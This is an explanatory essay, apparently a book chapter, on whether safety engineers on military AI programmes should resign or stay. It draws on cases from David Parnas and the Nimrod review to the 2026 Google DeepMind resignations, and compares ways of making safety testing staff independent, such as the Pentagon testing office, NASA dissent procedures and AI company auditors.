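The engineer, whoever employs them, can't describe the footage in an ordinary email or show it to a lawyer who lacks the right clearance. An inspector general or an intelligence or armed services committee can arrange a secure way to receive it. The engineer can usually also write an unclassified summary, but a security officer may have to approve it, and that officer may work for the command that deleted the sentence.

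## Resigning or staying

An engineer may report the missing winter tests to everyone the law allows, and the command may still field the vehicle-flagging model. The engineer then has to decide whether to keep working on it. The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it from inside, for example by refusing to sign a report or by complaining to an inspector general.

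A manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave. But Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. He also thought officials who oppose a policy tend to stay too long. They overrate their influence, and the worse the policy gets, the more they feel that someone sensible has to remain.

Many people who resign say they want to avoid complicity, which means contributing to another's wrong. If the army uses the vehicle model carefully in a justified war, the engineer is not contributing to a wrong. If the unit strikes every flagged vehicle without checking it, an engineer who knowingly keeps tuning the model is complicit. One who stays only to measure the errors and warn the commander contributes much less, and may prevent more harm than they help cause. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin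 argued in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that a person can be complicit to some degree and still be right to carry on. Their examples include aid workers who feed refugees in camps that killers control.

### "Someone less careful will take my place"

The replacement argument for staying has four premises:

1. If I leave, my employer will fill the post.
2. My replacement will be less careful than I am.
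3. Officials act on what the person in this post reports.
4. My work does no greater harm in other ways.
5. Therefore, I should stay.

Whether someone else would take the job matters less for a safety engineer than for a programmer. Losing a programmer slows the project down, but without a safety engineer it may speed up because nobody is checking the code. The case for staying is therefore stronger if the safety post would stay empty, unless the rules require the project to stop until someone fills it.

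Surveys give some idea of how easily an employer could replace someone who resigns, though the best known are now several years old. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost 60% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but fewer than 10% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of AI professionals at American companies in 2020. Most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department.

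Both surveys were done before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before armed forces began buying language models, and neither was about safety engineers. The results suggest that an employer in 2020 could have replaced an engineer on the vehicle model without much trouble, but would have found it harder if the model fired a weapon by itself. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC interview in which a Google DeepMind employee said that people early in their careers could replace colleagues who leave. On a classified project, the replacement would also need a security clearance, which can take many months.

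Engineers are poor judges of the second premise, because most people think they are more careful than the next candidate. They know more about the third. Suppose the vehicle model has ten serious gaps in its testing each year, and the engineer would find eight and a replacement five. If officials act on half of the reports, staying leads to 1.5 more repairs a year. If they act on one report in ten, it leads to 0.3 more, and if they act on none, staying achieves nothing. In general, the benefit is *n*(*c* − *r*)*a*, where *n* is the number of gaps, *c* and *r* are the shares that the engineer and the replacement would find, and *a* is the share of reports that officials act on. An engineer can only guess at *r*, but can estimate *a* from what happened to their own past reports.

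The fourth premise fails if the engineer's skill enables a use that the engineer thinks is wrong. For example, a command may decide to film twice as many vehicles because the model's error rate has halved.

### "My presence makes the programme look safe"

The main argument for leaving starts from the reassurance that safety staff give to other people:

1. Officials or the public treat the presence of safety staff as a sign that the programme is safe.
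2. The sign is misleading, because nobody acts on what those staff find.
3. My leaving would correct the false impression.
4. The false impression does more harm than my work does good.
5. Therefore, I should leave.

The first premise is plausible for OpenAI, which has told the public that its cleared staff are a safeguard. It is much less plausible for a civil servant whose post few outsiders know about, although an official may still rely on the civil servant's signature.

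The third premise is often the weakest in secret work. Someone who leaves a classified programme can't publish what they found there. The employer can fill the post and keep advertising its safety team, and outsiders may assume the engineer left for better pay. An engineer who stays could ask the company to stop citing the team as a safeguard, or to admit publicly that its researchers can't suspend a use of the technology.

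| Question | Evidence for staying | Evidence for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Do officials act on the findings? | They changed their plans after earlier reports | They ignored or altered earlier reports |
| Who would take over? | Nobody, or someone without the training | An equally careful colleague |
| Who relies on the engineer's presence? | Few people know about the post | The company or command cites it as a safeguard |
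| Can the engineer explain a resignation? | Secrecy or a contract prevents it | The reasons are unclassified and the engineer may publish them |

### David Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight, and the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop it. Two years later, the programme appointed the software engineer David Parnas, at $1,000 a day, to a panel on the computing it needed. He had advised the Navy on aircraft software for years and did not object to defence work, but he resigned on 28 June 1985, soon after the panel began to meet. He enclosed eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever be able to trust the software.

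Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under the loads in between, because small changes in load usually have small effects. Parnas pointed out that software doesn't behave like this. A large program has an enormous number of possible states, and a single wrong instruction can change the result completely, so testers learn little about the cases they haven't tried.

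Large programs usually become reliable because people use them, find errors and correct them. The shield's software would have had its first realistic test in a nuclear war. The battle would have lasted minutes, leaving no time for corrections. The shield's designers also couldn't have known what decoys the Soviet Union would use, or which sensors and weapons would survive the first explosions. Parnas concluded that AI would make matters worse, because programmers of the time built AI systems from rules of thumb that might fail in new conditions.

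He accepted that the software might happen to work, but he claimed that nobody could know this beforehand. The United States therefore wouldn't dare give up its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would build more in case the shield did work.

In a later essay, Parnas explained why he thought he had to resign. He wrote that professionals are responsible for their own actions and can't leave moral decisions to an authority. In his view, they must consider whether a task benefits society, and whether they are solving the real problem or only pleasing a supervisor. He said some colleagues privately shared his doubts but thought the programme would pay for useful research. He considered it dishonest to take the money on those terms, because the public would believe that the experts expected the shield to work.

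#### The panel members who stayed

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 that the computing was feasible if the programme chose the right design. They partly agreed with Parnas, and criticised contractors for treating software as an afterthought and for designs in which one central system coordinated the whole battle. They recommended many loosely connected groups of weapons that could each fight alone, so that a fault in one group would be less likely to disable the others and testers could check smaller pieces. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz, another member, defended the project's feasibility against Parnas in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 1985.

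Other supporters argued that the shield didn't have to be perfect, since stopping most missiles would still deter an attack. Parnas replied that nobody had any basis for a figure such as 90%. He also doubted that the groups would be independent, because they would have to share data to tell warheads from decoys.

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came closer to Parnas's view. It found that the system might have a significant probability of failing catastrophically in its first real battle. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so nobody learned whether the software would have worked.

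Parnas didn't stop the panel, but newspapers reported his resignation and other scientists could read and dispute his essays. The members who stayed had some influence on the design. Parnas was unusually well placed to resign. He had a university post to return to, and his argument used no secrets and concerned a flaw that he thought no amount of work could remove. An engineer on the vehicle model couldn't say the same of its flaws, because the command can film trucks in snow and measure the missing error rate with three months of tests.

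### Alex Turner's proposal at Google DeepMind

Turner voiced his objections for months before he left Google DeepMind. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes this in detail. He is one party to the dispute, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. He studied AI alignment and did not work inside the military programme.

Turner began in January 2026 by objecting to Google's sale of cloud services to immigration agencies. When the Defense Department threatened Anthropic in February, he turned to Google's own negotiations with the department. He guessed that Google's leaders wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers left, but might care if one star did. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

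About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do all he could to stop a deal that crossed certain red lines. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Turner then had lunch with Dean and brought a 25-page proposal, which he had written on his days off. Its main terms were:

- A person must have appropriate control over each use of force, and a neutral auditor must check this.
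- The government may not use Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who aren't already under investigation.
- Seven senior staff, two of them from the cloud business, advise on military contracts and can cause a delay of ten days at most.
- Google may overrule these advisers, but must disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report.

The proposal allowed logistics work and defences against incoming munitions. It left the final decision on contracts with Google's management, but was meant to make it embarrassing to ignore safety advice. It would have let a supplier forbid some lawful uses, which was the Defense Department's main complaint about Anthropic. Turner accepts that the department would have refused the terms, and argues that Google could then have walked away.

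Turner suggested that Dean lead the advisers, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner wrote to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him one.

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner found out that night from a group chat. He left on 9 June without another job, he writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

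#### What Google answered

The memo about "proudly" working with the military came from Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract and was providing access through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Management told employees this was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Turner guesses that the model runs on secure government servers that Google can't monitor.

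Hassabis had defended military work after Google dropped its pledge against weapons in 2025. He said that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values might not prevail, and that the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risks. These are reasons for making a deal but don't explain why nobody gave Turner a decision on his proposal.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, on the grounds that such a threat would have led to binding limits in the contract. This inference is weak, because Google might have let him leave, and by Turner's own account the department wouldn't have accepted the limits. Dean did leave in August to found a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). No public evidence connects his departure with the deal.

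Turner's campaign may have had some effect. The *New York Times* reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because its researchers had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 DeepMind signatures.

### Caitlin Kalinowski and Sofia Liguori

Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over how the company made its agreement with the Defense Department. She wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement offered a workable path for responsible uses and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*.

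Liguori objected to the work itself. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to make electricity grids more efficient, and came to believe that Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries would help kill people. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she first wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with Israel. A senior manager refused to let her raise it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and said the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide". Google has said that its work for Israel isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

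Different concessions might have kept each of them. More time and clearer limits might have satisfied Kalinowski, and Turner thinks he would have stayed a few months longer without the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, objected that Google could not see or control enough of what the Pentagon did with its AI. Better oversight would have addressed much of his objection. Only an end to the military contracts would have satisfied Liguori. René Mayrhofer, a Google security director who resigned in June, called himself a pacifist and said he would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare, according to Business Today (2026).

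Liguori's exit also shows how contracts can keep a resignation from informing the public. She said her employment contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke anyway. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. None of these five people is publicly known to have tested a military system, so their cases are a limited guide for an engineer who does.

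### Google's staff protests in 2018 and 2026

In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons work. In 2026 employees protested against the classified deal, but Google kept it.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | About 4,000 | Over 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
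| Share of Alphabet's workforce | About 5% of 80,000 | About 0.5% of 190,000 |
| Resignations | About a dozen reported | At least four public ones |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the contract |

The figure of 4,000 is from IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and the first count for 2026 is from AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 of the early 2026 signatories were directors or vice presidents. The fall in the share of staff who signed probably exaggerates the change in opinion, because the 2018 petition circulated for longer and fewer people knew about the later one. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter, since Google had never clearly announced the deal to staff.

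One explanation for the different outcomes is that employees have lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and companies' hopes that AI could replace engineers. She also said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder for employees to organise.

Competition and government pressure are another explanation. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Defense Department would have lost less if Google had refused. The department had also just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company that refused.

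The timing suggests that fear of such punishment can't be the whole explanation. Google had dropped its pledge against weapons a year before the department threatened Anthropic. TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, also without success. The threat may still have influenced the terms that Google accepted in 2026.

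It is harder to tell whether employees lost influence because layoffs weakened their position or because competition increased. If layoffs are the main cause, employees should also have lost influence over matters such as pay and remote work, whereas competition should mainly have reduced their influence over contracts that a rival would gladly take. The protesters' later plans suggest that they consider petitions too weak. Their union's campaign includes "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini, according to Fortune (2026).

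Staff objections may still succeed when a project is obviously a weapon and the company would lose little by dropping it. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling drone swarms. According to records that Bloomberg reviewed, the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources.

Even the 2018 victory did not end Maven, because other contractors continued the work. The replacement argument therefore applies to companies as well as individual engineers.

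### The case for staying in defence work

Engineers who stay have a strong case. A democracy needs armed forces, and those forces will use AI whatever any one engineer decides. When the AI fails, soldiers and civilians will die. Only someone with access can discover that test footage contains no snow, and a commander is more likely to listen to a colleague who wants the mission to succeed than to a protester outside. If everyone who worries about civilian deaths refuses this work, the army will get its models from people who worry less, and the refusal will not protect the drivers of the wrongly flagged trucks.

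Hassabis made a related argument to his biographer. He said he had tried to negotiate formal safeguards when Google bought DeepMind, but came to think that even a governance board would probably fail in a crisis. He decided instead to earn Google's trust, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table when Google made the Pentagon deal, and that the contract contains no binding limits. He also argues that people who stay after a company crosses their stated limit teach others to ignore their next warning. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, though outsiders can't check this.

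A test engineer has a better case for staying than an executive does, because the engineer's influence is easier to measure. An executive may get one chance to stop a contract, while a test engineer makes dozens of recommendations a year and can see whether officials restored a sentence, added a test or gave analysts more time. An engineer whose reports led to three such changes last year has good evidence for staying, even after losing the argument over the winter tests.

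But the worse a programme becomes, the more it seems to need careful people, so the argument for staying can keep an engineer there indefinitely. Turner's criticism of colleagues who signed the 2018 pledge suggests a partial remedy, which is to decide in advance what would justify leaving and tell someone who will remember. The engineer on the vehicle model might tell a cleared colleague that they will resign if the command hasn't begun winter tests by the first snowfall, or if it deletes the warning about snow again. The two should also agree on a notice period long enough to train a successor.

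## Making safety staff independent of the programme

An engineer who refuses to sign, complains to an inspector general or resigns is often using personal courage to make up for a badly designed organisation. The organisation can reduce the need for courage by making its safety staff independent, which means giving the people who want a system in use little power over the people who check it. Four questions test how independent an engineer is:

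- Who pays for the work?
- Who decides on promotion?
- Who can stop the work?
- Who hears an appeal when a manager rejects a finding?

Suppose an engineer wants winter tests for a model that flags vehicles in drone video. If the programme manager pays for the tests, the manager can cancel them. If the manager also writes the engineer's evaluation, the engineer can lose a promotion for objecting. The power to stop the work for even ten days can be useful, because it gives a senior official time to read the objection. An appeal to the manager's own boss is weak if both have promised to deliver in three weeks.

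Procedures can then make safety reporting depend less on engineers' courage. Suppose every test report must list the conditions in which the unit will use the model, with a result beside each one. If the model hasn't been tested in snow, the engineer simply follows the form by leaving that result blank, and a manager who wants to hide the gap has to falsify the report. Participants in the 2008 workshop on military medicine made a similar point about doctors, who need organisational support to handle dilemmas without "heroic tactics". The Institute of Medicine also recorded a suggestion for an ombudsperson who would investigate individual complaints and publish anonymous, aggregated results.

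### Colonel Burton and the Bradley

The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. In the early 1980s James Burton, an Air Force colonel working on weapons testing in the Defense Secretary's office, wanted the Army to fire Soviet-type weapons at fully loaded Bradleys to see what would happen to the soldiers inside. In his 1993 book *The Pentagon Wars*, he wrote that Army testers had instead used weaker Romanian rockets and filled the fuel tanks with water.

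The Army argued for starting with less realistic tests because a loaded vehicle may burn to the ground after one shot, destroying much of the evidence about how the damage spread. Testers can learn more from each expensive vehicle by first firing at parts of it and using computer models to estimate the rest. This is a sensible way to begin, but it can't establish whether a crew would survive a fire in a vehicle full of fuel and ammunition.

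Burton's position failed most of the four tests. The Army paid for the vehicle and ran the laboratory that tested it, and Burton could not stop production. He worked outside the Army, but the Air Force still controlled his career. It tried to move him away from Washington, and members of Congress intervened. In 1986 it gave him a choice between another posting and retirement, and he retired.

Congress made live-fire testing law later that year. Before a covered system enters full production, testers must load it with its normal fuel and explosives and fire at it with the weapons it is likely to face in combat. The Defense Secretary can waive the full test only by certifying to Congress, early in the programme, that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Army also gave the Bradley more armour and a lining to catch fragments.

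The next officer in Burton's position could cite the statute instead of having to win the same argument again. But the law covers how well vehicles survive attack and how well weapons destroy their targets, so it probably wouldn't require anyone to test the vehicle model in snow.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot air duct.

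BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, prepared the Nimrod aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence's project team between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, called the work a "lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent safety case would probably have prevented the accident.

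Haddon-Cave found that engineers had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open when it handed over the work, and gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished. The safety case rated the risk of a fuel leak near the duct as improbable, although Nimrods had a history of leaks. The project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ's staff approved it without reading all the reports. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five from the armed forces and the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ.

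QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but its customer was the project team that wanted the safety case finished. An outside adviser in that position has a commercial reason to avoid raising objections. Promotion in the armed forces had similar effects. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that officers who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget. Haddon-Cave blamed years of cuts and reorganisation for much of this change, so better individual engineers might not have been enough.

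The Military Aviation Authority, which opened in April 2010, writes the safety rules for British military flying, approves the organisations that design and maintain aircraft, and audits them. It sits outside the project teams and the commands that fly the aircraft, so neither can overrule it on what the rules require. The new system also made named senior commanders personally responsible for risks to life in their units.

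Many of the authority's staff are serving officers who later return to their own services, so it only partly passes the promotion test. It also deals with aircraft safety. If the vehicle model ran on a British drone, the authority's remit would cover whether the software could make the drone crash, but probably not whether it wrongly flagged a truck.

### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles jamming in Vietnam. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. For a major weapon programme, the process has four main steps:

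1. The service that is buying the weapon draws up a plan for realistic tests, and the director decides whether the plan is adequate.
2. The service's own test agency runs the tests, generally without the manufacturer's staff.
3. The director's staff analyse the results.
4. The director reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works, and full production can't begin before that report.

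The director can therefore delay a weapon by rejecting an inadequate plan, but can't veto the weapon itself. The Secretary can go ahead despite a damning report, although Congress will also have read it. This fits the principle that experts report risks and officials decide whether to accept them.

The weak point is money, because the Secretary controls the office's budget and staff. In the May 2025 memo that cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, the Department of Defense also limited it to one senior executive. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian posts before the cuts, with people in 106 of them. A defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower figure of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. An appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a third set of numbers,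 for authorised civilian posts in each area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The counts probably cover different groups of staff, but all imply a cut of more than 60%. The apparent recovery to 45 posts is also uncertain, because GAO labels these posts civilian, but the 30 civilians and 15 military staff that the memo allowed also total 45.

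The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. By the appendix's figures, the workload still rose from about three programmes per post to almost six in June 2025. With 45 posts and the same list, it would be just under four. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know.

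Besides staff, the office lost the deputy director posts held by its senior executives, who had dealt with the services' weapon buyers on fairly equal terms. A stoppage on a support contract interrupted its access to test data for about two months. The office also has less secure space for reading classified material, which would matter for an AI system on a classified network.

#### The reasons for the cuts

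Hegseth said the reorganisation would save $300 million a year and help weapons reach troops faster. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, two Democrats in Congress objected that by May 2026 the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They also revealed that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had taken part in the internal review that led to the cuts.

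Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, reported another reason from anonymous sources. They said the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield, had helped to trigger the decision. The public can't check this claim, but if it is true, the office lost much of its staff partly because it was about to do its job on a programme the administration cared about.

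Congress has since required the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It didn't specify a number of staff, so the department can argue that 30 are enough. In June 2026 the office was still reviewing its workload.

Oversight is weakest for the programmes that the department buys fastest. According to Scanlon, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new technology in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid realistic tests.

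Outsiders have also lost an easy way to see what the office finds. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. The department called this a security measure. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the department's website in mid-August and published its own links to them. It argues that the removal breaks laws requiring unclassified public reports. The office had written these reports for public release, though an enemy could still learn something from a collection of known weaknesses.

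### Formal dissent at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing at launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing during the flight, but managers did not obtain them. The investigators recommended a technical authority funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

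NASA now has separate chains of authority for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the agreement of the relevant technical authority, and where people are exposed to the risk, they or their representatives must consent. The consent requirement doesn't transfer to military AI programmes, because a truck driver under a military drone can't consent the way an astronaut can.

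At NASA, anyone who disagrees with a decision on technical or safety grounds can ask for a formal dissent. The two sides first write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They present it together to the next level of both management and the technical authority. If that doesn't settle the matter, the dissent can continue up both chains to the NASA administrator, and the file records each decision. Because both sides prepare the document, it is harder for managers to soften an objection on its way up, as they did before the Challenger launch.

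In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against the next shuttle launch because foam might again come off part of the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that if the shuttle was damaged, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. The two men recorded their objections but did not appeal, since they accepted that the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence of who had judged the risk better. Griffin knew of their objections when he accepted the risk, and both men kept their jobs.

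The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, has long let its employees submit a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with an agency position. Managers appoint a small panel that had no part in the original decision, and the employee can suggest one of its members. The panel reports to a senior official, who decides. The employee can appeal to the head of the agency's staff and can ask the agency to publish the file.

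Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until the owner proved it was safe. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running, but the public could read both sides of the argument.

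The commission releases closed cases individually, so they give no simple success rate. Such a rate would also be misleading, because it would omit any cases in which managers correct a document as soon as an employee threatens to file, as well as employees who stay silent because they expect to lose or fear for their careers. A panel drawn from the same agency does better on the test of appeal than on the test of promotion, because its members and the dissenter all work for the organisation whose decision the panel is judging.

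### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It requires project teams to consider safety, legal and ethical risks from the first design until the system leaves service, and to keep testing models that change. Each major defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. Serious ethical risks go to more senior officials and can reach ministers.

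The rules would give the engineer a good reason to ask about snow before anyone had bought the vehicle model. They also make it hard for a senior officer to claim that AI risk was somebody else's responsibility. But the responsible officer works for an organisation that wants to use AI, and the ministry has told that organisation to adopt it quickly. On pay and promotion, this arrangement is closer to the one before the Nimrod accident than to that of the Military Aviation Authority. JSP 936 is also policy, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. If the officer overruled an engineer, the engineer would mostly have to use the ministry's ordinary routes for raising concerns.

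### Safety teams and auditors at AI companies

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord relies on the companies to regulate themselves. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

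The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

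An internal team is useful if it has skilled people and access to the models, but the company pays and promotes its members. Outside auditors have a different employer, but the company chooses them and can replace them. QinetiQ was in a similar position because the Nimrod project team was its customer. American financial auditors had the same problem. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, a 2002 law made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor at each listed company and created a body to inspect the auditors' work. The AI companies' board committees could likewise hire the AI auditors if the companies let them. No outside body yet inspects the auditors' work under the accord.

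The published commitments don't mention classified work. An auditor could see a classified deployment only if the government granted a clearance and access to that particular programme, which the company cannot do. Without that access, the auditor could examine how a company trained a language model and what its general tests found, but not how a military unit used it to rank the vehicles flagged in winter. The audit could then be accurate about the model but omit its most dangerous use, and the public might assume it covered both.

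The government could give security clearances to some auditors, but that would also let it exclude them. The task force has its own conflict of interest. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, led the Defense Department's side of the dispute with Anthropic. Both have reason to want capable models in classified use. GAO and the inspectors general may be better placed to audit secret deployments because they already have cleared staff and don't depend on the companies for money, though they would need more people who understand AI.

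The accord also covers only some military suppliers. Microsoft, Amazon and Anduril are not among the six.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who promotes | Who can stop the work | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testing office | The department, outside the programme's budget | The office; the president appoints its director | The director can reject a test plan, but can't veto the weapon | The Secretary; Congress also gets the report |
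| NASA technical authority | NASA, outside the programme | A separate technical chain | It can withhold agreement until a higher official decides | Both chains, up to the administrator |
| Nuclear commission's panel | The agency | The agency | The panel only advises | The head of the agency's staff |
| Responsible officer under JSP 936 | The organisation using the AI | The ministry or armed forces | Senior officials or ministers | Mostly the ordinary chain |
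| AI company's safety team | The company | The company | Not public | Not public; a board committee may review compliance |
| AI company's outside auditor | The company | The audit firm | No published power | Not public |

### Delay, duplication and distance from users

Independent staff can slow a programme down, and soldiers may die during the delay, so a time limit on holds helps. On the earlier assumptions, 3.5 more soldiers die for every 10,000 vehicles filmed without the vehicle model. If the drones film 500 vehicles during a ten-day hold, the expected number of extra deaths is about 0.18. But if later checks are poor, using the model leads to about ten mistaken strikes over the winter. Assuming one death per strike and a quick fix once somebody orders it, the hold is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 57 chance of preventing those strikes. A three-month hold would need a much better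 chance.

Testing offices also get blamed for delays caused by faulty equipment. If a test shows that a radio doesn't work, fixing it takes time, but the troops would have needed a working radio anyway. The Pentagon's testing office made this argument about its own record for years. It had an obvious interest in the conclusion, and some tests do take longer than necessary.

The objection about duplicated staff is partly right, because the services already have test agencies and the director's office reviews their work. Suppose a programme has ten serious gaps in its testing and the service's testers find eight. An equally good second reviewer who examines the raw data independently would find 80% of the remaining two on average, leaving 0.4. A reviewer who only reads the first team's report may find neither. This is why QinetiQ's approval added little to the Nimrod safety case. Duplication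 is wasteful when the second team repeats the first team's assumptions, and a smaller office with too many programmes is more likely to do that.

Testers who work far from the users may also demand the wrong tests. Someone at headquarters might insist on months of desert trials for a unit going to Norway. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Defense Department involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds and keep asking users what they need. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Early involvement would have helped with the vehicle model, because an engineer who knew in spring that the unit would deploy in snow could have had the footage ready by autumn.

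A safety engineer who works closely with a unit's analysts every day may start to share their impatience. The engineer can still sit with them if another office pays the engineer's salary and writes the evaluation. Ship's doctors and company accountants have long worked under similar arrangements. The unit's commander should be able to comment on whether the engineer is helpful and understands the mission, but not on whether the error rate the engineer reported was welcome.
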